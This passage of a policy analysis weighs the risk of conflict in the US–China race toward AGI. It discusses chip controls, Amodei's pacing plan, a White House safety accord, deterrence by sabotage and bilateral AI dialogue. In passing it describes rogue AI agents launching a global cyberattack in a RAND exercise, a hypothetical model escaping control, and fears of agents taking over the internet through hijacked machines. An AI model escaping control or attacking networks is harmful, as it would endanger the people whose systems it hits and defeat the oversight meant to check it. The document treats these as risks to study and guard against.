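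CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first. Stealing a model is often better for a follower than bombing the data centre that trained it, because the follower gains the capability as well as reducing the leader's advantage. IAPS likewise suggests that China may not attack if it is confident of catching up quickly, perhaps by stealing finished models. But if China has far fewer chips, it might not be able to compete even with the same models.

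### Whether AGI could be decisive

The argument that AI could give one state a decisive advantage starts with a small lead that grows quickly once AI automates AI research. IAPS describes how the leading state could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects while turning its lead into an economic, industrial and finally military advantage. That state could also invent entirely new weapons. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told Congress that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). His example was a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not launch one in return.

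IAPS points out that no single threshold separates superintelligence from earlier AI, so the United States would not automatically dominate China by reaching it a week earlier. Dominance would depend on the gap in capabilities. If Chinese AI always remains nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose its power.

A short lag could still be decisive if AI greatly speeds up progress. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could well bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a one-week lead would equal only ten weeks of ordinary progress, but a six-month lead would equal five years.

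CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. A country or company that had AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence by using it for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. In some cases this might not work. A design for a better missile, for example, still requires factories, materials and tests. Spies might also copy the technology before its owner gained much from it, as some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect.

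James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, gives several reasons to doubt that AGI would bring a decisive military advantage. An attacker could not fully rehearse a first strike, and a well-prepared nuclear power could use decoys and random movements, keep its command systems off computer networks, and find other ways to deliver its warheads. He also thinks AGI could not build a perfect defence against the weapons that survived the strike.

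A first strike would have to be almost perfectly reliable to destroy every launcher in a large arsenal. Suppose the defender has 300 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 5% chance of destroying them all, and three survive on average. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.98% chance of destroying each one.

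Assuming that launchers fail independently favours the defender. If AI found a flaw that disabled every launcher at once, the number of launchers would not matter, which is why keeping command systems off networks is so important. IAPS thinks that even a more exotic attack, in which tiny drones block the launch mechanisms, would probably leave dozens of warheads usable.

Even if Fearon is right, China could have a lot to lose. IAPS counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party falls or if China is no longer a great power. Nuclear weapons protect a country from invasion, but would do little against a rival whose economy grew much faster or whose AI ran effective propaganda campaigns. Nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over propaganda. Fearon thinks AGI's main danger to national security is that it could help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction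 or undermine societies from within.

A state that doubted its nuclear forces would survive could also respond dangerously without attacking. Rendall and colleagues note that automating launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system. Automation could strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain, but it would also increase the risk that a faulty system starts a nuclear war.

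### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller distinguishes strategic reality, or what AGI can actually do, from strategic perception, or what leaders think it can do, and argues that stability depends on perception. If Chinese leaders wrongly believed that American AI was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have the same reason to attack as if it were true. Fearon's argument reduces the danger only if those leaders know and accept it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that rivals may act on rumours that a country is months from AGI, long before any system has transformative abilities.

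Foreign governments may also misjudge who controls American AI. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington controls a private laboratory's AGI, but Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. If that attitude is common in Beijing, an American company could alarm China even if the US government had no plans to use the company's technology.

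American leaders have encouraged the belief that the race will have one winner. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. According to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), he turned down those calls on 2 October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, and instead announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six American technology companies.

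In public, Chinese officials usually talk about cooperation. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise the technology. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. In May 2026 Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

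These statements are weak evidence of what either government would do in a crisis. Trump's words suggest that he sees AI as a great prize, but a leader who expects to stay ahead has little reason to attack. His words may have more effect in Beijing, where they could strengthen the belief that losing the race would be disastrous. A country that is behind would benefit from a rule against monopolies, so it would say what Li said whatever it privately believed.

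RAND has used exercises to explore how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which participants learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that an American company had passed a threshold it claimed was AGI and wanted government support. They had to advise the president on how to respond.

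Across six runs of this scenario, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider options that could destabilise relations with China. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

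The exercise supports Mueller's point, because participants who faced the same events gave different advice depending on what they believed about AGI. But it cannot show how likely an attack is, because participants faced no real consequences for recommending aggression and RAND chose a scenario that put them under pressure.

Participants also had to decide whether to believe the technical claims behind China's timetable and the company's announcement. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. A similar problem arose in another exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, in which rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack and working out who was responsible was essential to the international response. Washington might retaliate against China if it mistook such an attack for Chinese sabotage.

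### Whether a faster race would be safer

In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when nobody knows how close anyone else is. She starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. When a state cannot tell whether a rival is arming for defence or attack, it assumes the worst and arms in response, which alarms the rival. Each may come to think it is better to strike now than to face a stronger enemy later.

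AI makes this worse, in her view, because progress is hidden in software, data and private computing clusters. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances for a fatal mistake. She compares this period to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quick and visible transition would shorten the period of danger. AGI could then help leaders avoid wars by predicting how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

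The Cuban example does not fit her argument well. American satellites had disproved the missile gap by September 1961, and historians often explain Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba the following year partly as an attempt to make up for Soviet weakness. Clear information about a wide gap may therefore have helped cause the crisis.

Much of the benefit Kreps describes also comes from openness rather than speed. She assumes that governments can see roughly how much computing power a rival is using and how well its models perform. But a fast race gives developers more reason to hide their progress, and she accepts that a state that revealed its progress could lose out to one that did not. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the speed of the race is the danger, because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. A fast power shift also leaves less time to negotiate.

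Their timetables differ too. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, that period is nearly over and can't be shortened much.

Uncertainty can also prevent an attack. In Patell and Guest's account, an adversary is easier to reassure if it doubts that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse one. If it expects to catch up later, it needs to feel safe only until then. Whether uncertainty is dangerous therefore depends on what leaders would think if they knew the truth. Better information would calm a Chinese leader who wrongly suspects a secret American breakthrough, but it could provoke an attack if the breakthrough were real.

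### When a narrow gap makes an attack more likely

The alarmed leader in the last column of the earlier table held back because the rival seemed unlikely to get far enough ahead. Neither side has much to gain from an attack if both expect a narrow gap to last, but a side that expects the gap to widen quickly may have reason to attack at once, while briefly delaying the rival could still change who wins.

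| Condition | A narrow gap raises the risk if | A narrow gap lowers the risk if |
|---|---|---|
| Expected size of the gap | One side seems about to pull away for good | Both expect the follower to keep up |
| Value of a delay | The attacker could overtake during it | The attacker depends on copying its victim |
| Use of AGI | Leaders expect it to bring military power within months | It spreads slowly, so the follower can adapt |
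| Nuclear forces | A government fears that it will soon be unable to retaliate | Both are confident that their forces would survive |
| Knowledge of the rival | Leaders suspect a hidden breakthrough | Each can see that the other is not about to pull away |
| Relations | The countries are already fighting, for example over Taiwan | Neither expects the other to threaten its survival |

IAPS argues that if AI progress is slow, neither side may ever gain a decisive advantage, so an attack would be unnecessary. If progress is extremely fast, the lagging side may not notice in time to act. An attack is most likely if the gap widens over months or a few years, because the lagging side can then see it coming but can't catch up. China might also miss the warning signs because many influential people there doubt that today's methods can lead to superintelligence.

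In late 2026 the conditions for an open attack were mostly absent. China was only half a year behind, both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and AGI was not Beijing's overriding goal. Cyberattacks were a more realistic danger, since governments already use them against each other in peacetime. The risk of a worse attack would rise if an American company automated most of its research and began to widen its lead over China, especially if Chinese leaders learned of it while they still thought they could stop it.

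## Choosing a response to a narrow gap

A response to a narrow gap can affect the size of the gap, how both sides expect it to change, how much the loser stands to lose, or what each side believes about the other. Most responses affect several of these, and some make racing less dangerous but an attack more likely.

### Widening the lead

The United States tries to stay ahead mainly by limiting China's supply of chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy is the H200, and only with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the 16 November rule on overseas data centres requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

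Chip controls slow the follower's own research, while protection against theft and distillation slows its copying. By IFP's figures, reducing copying would do more to extend the American lead. If copying stopped completely, the lead would be about 13 months, within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. If copying still closed half of the gap, the United States would need about 170 times China's computing power for a 12-month lead, compared with 16 times today.

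For China, a lead that grows from six months to 13 months is a power shift. Wider leads may bring sabotage long before they bring war. In the example based on Patell and Guest's model, an alarmed leader who thought the rival had only a 10% chance of getting far enough ahead had no reason to act. With the same invented numbers, sabotage becomes worthwhile once that chance reaches 14%, but missile strikes don't become worthwhile until it reaches 83%.

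The most worrying precedent is from July 1941, when the United States responded to Japan's expansion in Asia by freezing Japanese assets, which cut off most of Japan's oil. Japanese leaders expected their reserves to run down within about two years, and in December they attacked. Chip controls are much less drastic. China makes its own chips and can still buy the H200, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says it has ordered few while it tries to build its own supply chain. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. But if they catch up, the controls will no longer work, and the United States will also have lost the sales.

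A policy that holds the gap steady should alarm China less than one that keeps widening it. HeadTopics reports that President Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. If the United States always sold chips of about that age, China's hardware would lag by a roughly constant amount. China would also have more computing power than under a ban, so the American lead would be smaller.

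Protecting models from theft looks less hostile than a trade ban, and companies need that protection against criminals anyway. But it also removes an alternative to force, because a follower that can neither buy chips nor copy models has fewer ways to close the gap, and sabotage is one of those that remain.

### Amodei's proposals for pacing

The best-known plan for slowing down comes from the head of a company in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

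1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training methods and report incidents as well as test finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. He notes that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
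3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The steps need not come in order, but the first makes the others easier to check. In models of repeated races, a company paces only while it can tell that its rivals are pacing too. Evaluators inside each company could provide that assurance without publishing the company's research.

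Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. The slowdown needed to gain that time depends on how close those capabilities are. If they are three years away at today's speed, slowing down by 25% gains a year. If they are six months away, gaining a year requires cutting the speed by two thirds, which companies and governments will find harder to accept.

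Amodei also says that the United States would keep its lead under coordinated pacing. In the simple model of copying, this holds only if the leader protects its work. If the leader halves its speed and copying continues, a six-month gap shrinks to about two months within a year. If the leader halves its speed and copying stops, the gap stays at six months. Pacing and protection therefore partly offset each other's effects on the gap, and a government that wanted to avoid a power shift could adjust them together.

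Amodei explicitly calls for this combination in his second essay, published in November, which proposes talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". He proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Zvi reports that Amodei also backs three bills on chips (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). Zvi supports them too, but thinks the American lead is large enough to make competition with China a weak objection to a pause. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined.

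### How companies and governments responded

Other company heads responded warmly. Sam Altman agreed that pacing is needed and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

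A company can easily support a pacing agreement until it has to slow down. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to give evaluators access, but Zvi finds that neither gives them the full access it promised, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who cannot see the most valuable research may miss the work that a pacing agreement would limit.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump refused to put "brakes" on AI and estimated the American lead at one to two years, roughly two to four times what the tests show. The claim about slack implies that a president who believed this should feel free to slow down. Trump instead expects the race to have a winner and a loser, and IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him as saying it is "probably not going to have a second place". A leader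 who thinks the prize is that large may want to extend even a two-year lead.

Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's plan for a different reason. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, which described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of global rule-making. This hostility is understandable, since the plan would ask China to limit its AI while the United States continued to deny it chips. Beijing does not reject cooperation on safety altogether. At his November meeting with Trump, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

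### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons;
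- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest.

The signatories will also meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord resembles Amodei's first step more than his second, because it sets no limit on how fast anyone can go. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

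Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still comply. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon among those who attended the meeting but did not sign.

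An agreement like this can reduce the pressure to cut safety if each company believes the others will keep it. The text leaves open turning the promises into law, which would give companies a much better reason to trust the others to keep them. Until then, the agreement could do some harm if Congress treats it as a substitute for a law. It has no direct effect on the gap with China, whose companies are not part of it.

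### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on fear instead of trust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will first spy on the project, then covertly interfere with its training runs, then openly attack its data centres or power supply with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb them. If each state knows this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. The threat is meant to reduce the expected shift by stopping any state from pulling away, and it leaves today's gap unchanged.

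The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which states threaten to retaliate after an attack. Under the AI version, a state threatens to attack a rival that has attacked nobody, because of a capability the rival is still building. This is closer to the preventive strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria, where the attacker had to judge how far a hidden programme had got.

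Researchers at RAND doubt that the threat would work or that an attack would stay limited. Mazarr thinks there are too many targets to hit without nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash find that preventive attacks over AGI are unlikely, which also weakens the doctrine, since a government is unlikely to give up a sprint for fear of an attack it does not expect. A country whose data centres were struck might also retaliate against far more than the attacker's AI.

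Hendrycks and his co-authors answer some of this. An attacker who can ruin a training run with a few hidden faults does not need to destroy every target. They suggest that states keep a conflict limited by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake. They also think AI powers already face this threat. If they are right, states can only choose whether to agree on rules for a situation that is already dangerous.

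Those answers are stronger for sabotage than for bombing, but weak sabotage may not deter a sprint. Suppose a sprint would put a state six months further ahead and successful sabotage would set it back by a year. If the state cares only about the time gained or lost, the threat deters it only if sabotage has more than a 50% chance of success. A rival would also find algorithmic progress harder to see than a new data centre, so it might attack too late.

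The doctrine can also clash with other good policies. It works only while projects remain vulnerable, so a government that relies on it has a reason to leave its own data centres less protected than they could be. Criminals could exploit the same weaknesses. A state that starts to harden its data centres may look as if it is preparing to sprint, which could provoke the sabotage it was trying to prevent.

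### Resilience and reassurance

The Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller, both at RAND, aims to make losing the race less dangerous. A state that could withstand a period when only its rival had AGI would have less need to accept any risk to win, or to attack its rival.

Much of this resilience would come from ordinary precautions. Besides protecting its nuclear forces in the ways Fearon describes, a state can fix flaws in the software that runs its power grid and prepare to adopt new technology quickly. A narrow gap makes this easier because a follower six months behind has only six months to get through, though AI could make those months far more eventful than usual.

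Resilience is especially useful because one side can build it without the other's agreement. But some defences also make it safer for a state to attack. If the United States became much better at surviving Chinese cyberattacks and missiles, Chinese leaders might wonder whether it was preparing to strike first. Protecting the forces a state would retaliate with is less threatening than protecting the whole country against retaliation. Improving China's own resilience would reassure Chinese leaders most, but Washington has rarely seen that as its job.

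Mazarr favours mutual restraint, in which each side refrains from the actions that would most frighten the other. A leader could, for example, stay out of its rival's nuclear command networks even if its AI found a way in. Such restraint faces the commitment problem. It is more believable if the rival can observe it and if going back on it would take time, but a promise about how a state will use software is hard for a rival to check and fairly quick to break.

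In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on one form of restraint, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement as separate from the competition for AI supremacy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. In the same article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. The agreement may lower the risk of accidental war, but it does little for a government that fears what its rival's leaders will deliberately choose to do.

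Patell and Guest's model suggests a formula that shows how much these measures would have to achieve. Each measure lowers one of the alarmed leader's estimates. Hardening lowers the estimated chance that an attack works, resilience the chance that a decisive advantage is possible, pacing the chance that the rival gets far enough ahead, and reassurance the chance that the rival would abuse its lead.

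| Estimates cut in half | Value of sabotage (cost 2) | Value of missile strikes (cost 15) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 28.8 |
| One | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Two | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Three | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The figure of 15 for the downside of missile strikes assumes a 15% risk that they lead to nuclear war. Halving any one estimate is then enough to make the strikes not worthwhile, while ruling out sabotage requires halving three. The numbers are invented, but the contrast would hold for any leader who sees little downside to sabotage. A combination of modest measures may prevent war and still leave the two countries hacking each other's data centres.

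### The dialogue between the United States and China

Communication changes beliefs about the gap without changing the gap itself. The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) both report these terms, which suggests that neither government exaggerated the result.

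Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent wants the talks to let each side warn the other promptly of serious incidents, and expects the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The warning channel addresses a problem in RAND's exercise, where participants had to work out who was responsible for an attack by rogue AI agents. If an American model escaped control and attacked Chinese networks, a quick warning might keep Beijing from treating it as an act of war. Shared testing methods could also make a follower's systems safer without making them more capable.

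It is unclear whether the November round took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as the 27th, and on the 24th Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was a leaders' meeting of about an hour that also covered trade and Taiwan. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly atmosphere and a continuing dispute over AI chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the new American chip rule, issued three days earlier, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The two governments can evidently tighten controls and talk at the same time, but it is not known how long they can keep doing both.

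One risk is that the AI talks depend on trade relations. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a government angry about tariffs could suspend the dialogue. Disputes have interrupted military contacts before. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials from the two countries held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November 2026, but the American side gave no details of any agreement.

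A channel can also be misused. A state could report a real attack as an accident, or learn from a rival's warning which of the rival's systems had failed. After one false report, the other side might ignore a true one. Even so, a channel costs very little, and the two sides need to set it up before a crisis so that they have time to learn to trust it.

### Matching the response to the gap

The gap among American companies is narrow and the lead changes often, so shared safety rules are the obvious response. The gap between the United States and China is also narrow, but it may be starting to widen. The United States has more reason to reassure China before the new American chip controls take full effect than afterward, when Chinese leaders may already have decided that China is about to fall permanently behind.

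| Gap | Main danger | Suitable responses | What could make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, stable | Both sides neglect safety | Pacing and common rules, with evaluators who can check both sides; an incident channel | A sprint or new export controls that start a power shift |
| Narrow, shifting | The side losing ground attacks or sabotages its rival | Reassurance and crisis communication; pacing by the side that is pulling ahead; protected nuclear forces | Tighter controls just as the leader nears a breakthrough; vague threats of sabotage |
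| Wide, stable | The leader wastes its slack, or the follower turns to sabotage | Safety work by the leader; protection against theft; resilience on both sides | Using the lead to threaten the follower |
| Wide and widening | The follower fears that it will soon be at the leader's mercy | Restraint that the leader cannot easily reverse; resilience for the follower | Cutting off the follower's peaceful ways of catching up |
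| Wide but closing | The leader attacks to keep its advantage, or stops spending time on safety | A settlement while the leader still has something to offer; verified pacing by both sides | Trying to restore the old lead by force |
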